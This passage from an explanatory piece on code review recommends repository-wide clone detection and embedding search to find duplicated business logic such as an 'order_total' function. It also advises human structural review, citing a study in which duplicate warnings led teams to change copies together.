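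A clone detector should compare each change with the whole repository, since checking only the edited file would miss a second `order_total` elsewhere. Its minimum match length should be short enough to catch short business rules, and it should ignore variable names. An embedding search can suggest functions that do the same job with different code, but a programmer needs to confirm them. The evidence for this check is indirect. In Wagner and colleagues' study, a team whose tool warned of duplicates usually changed the copies together, but the study didn't involve AI agents.

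Human reviewers should then look at the structure of the code. They can use length or complexity warnings to decide where to start, but clearing the warnings shouldn't be the goal. For the order report, a reviewer could count the places a programmer would have to edit to add the 20% discount.
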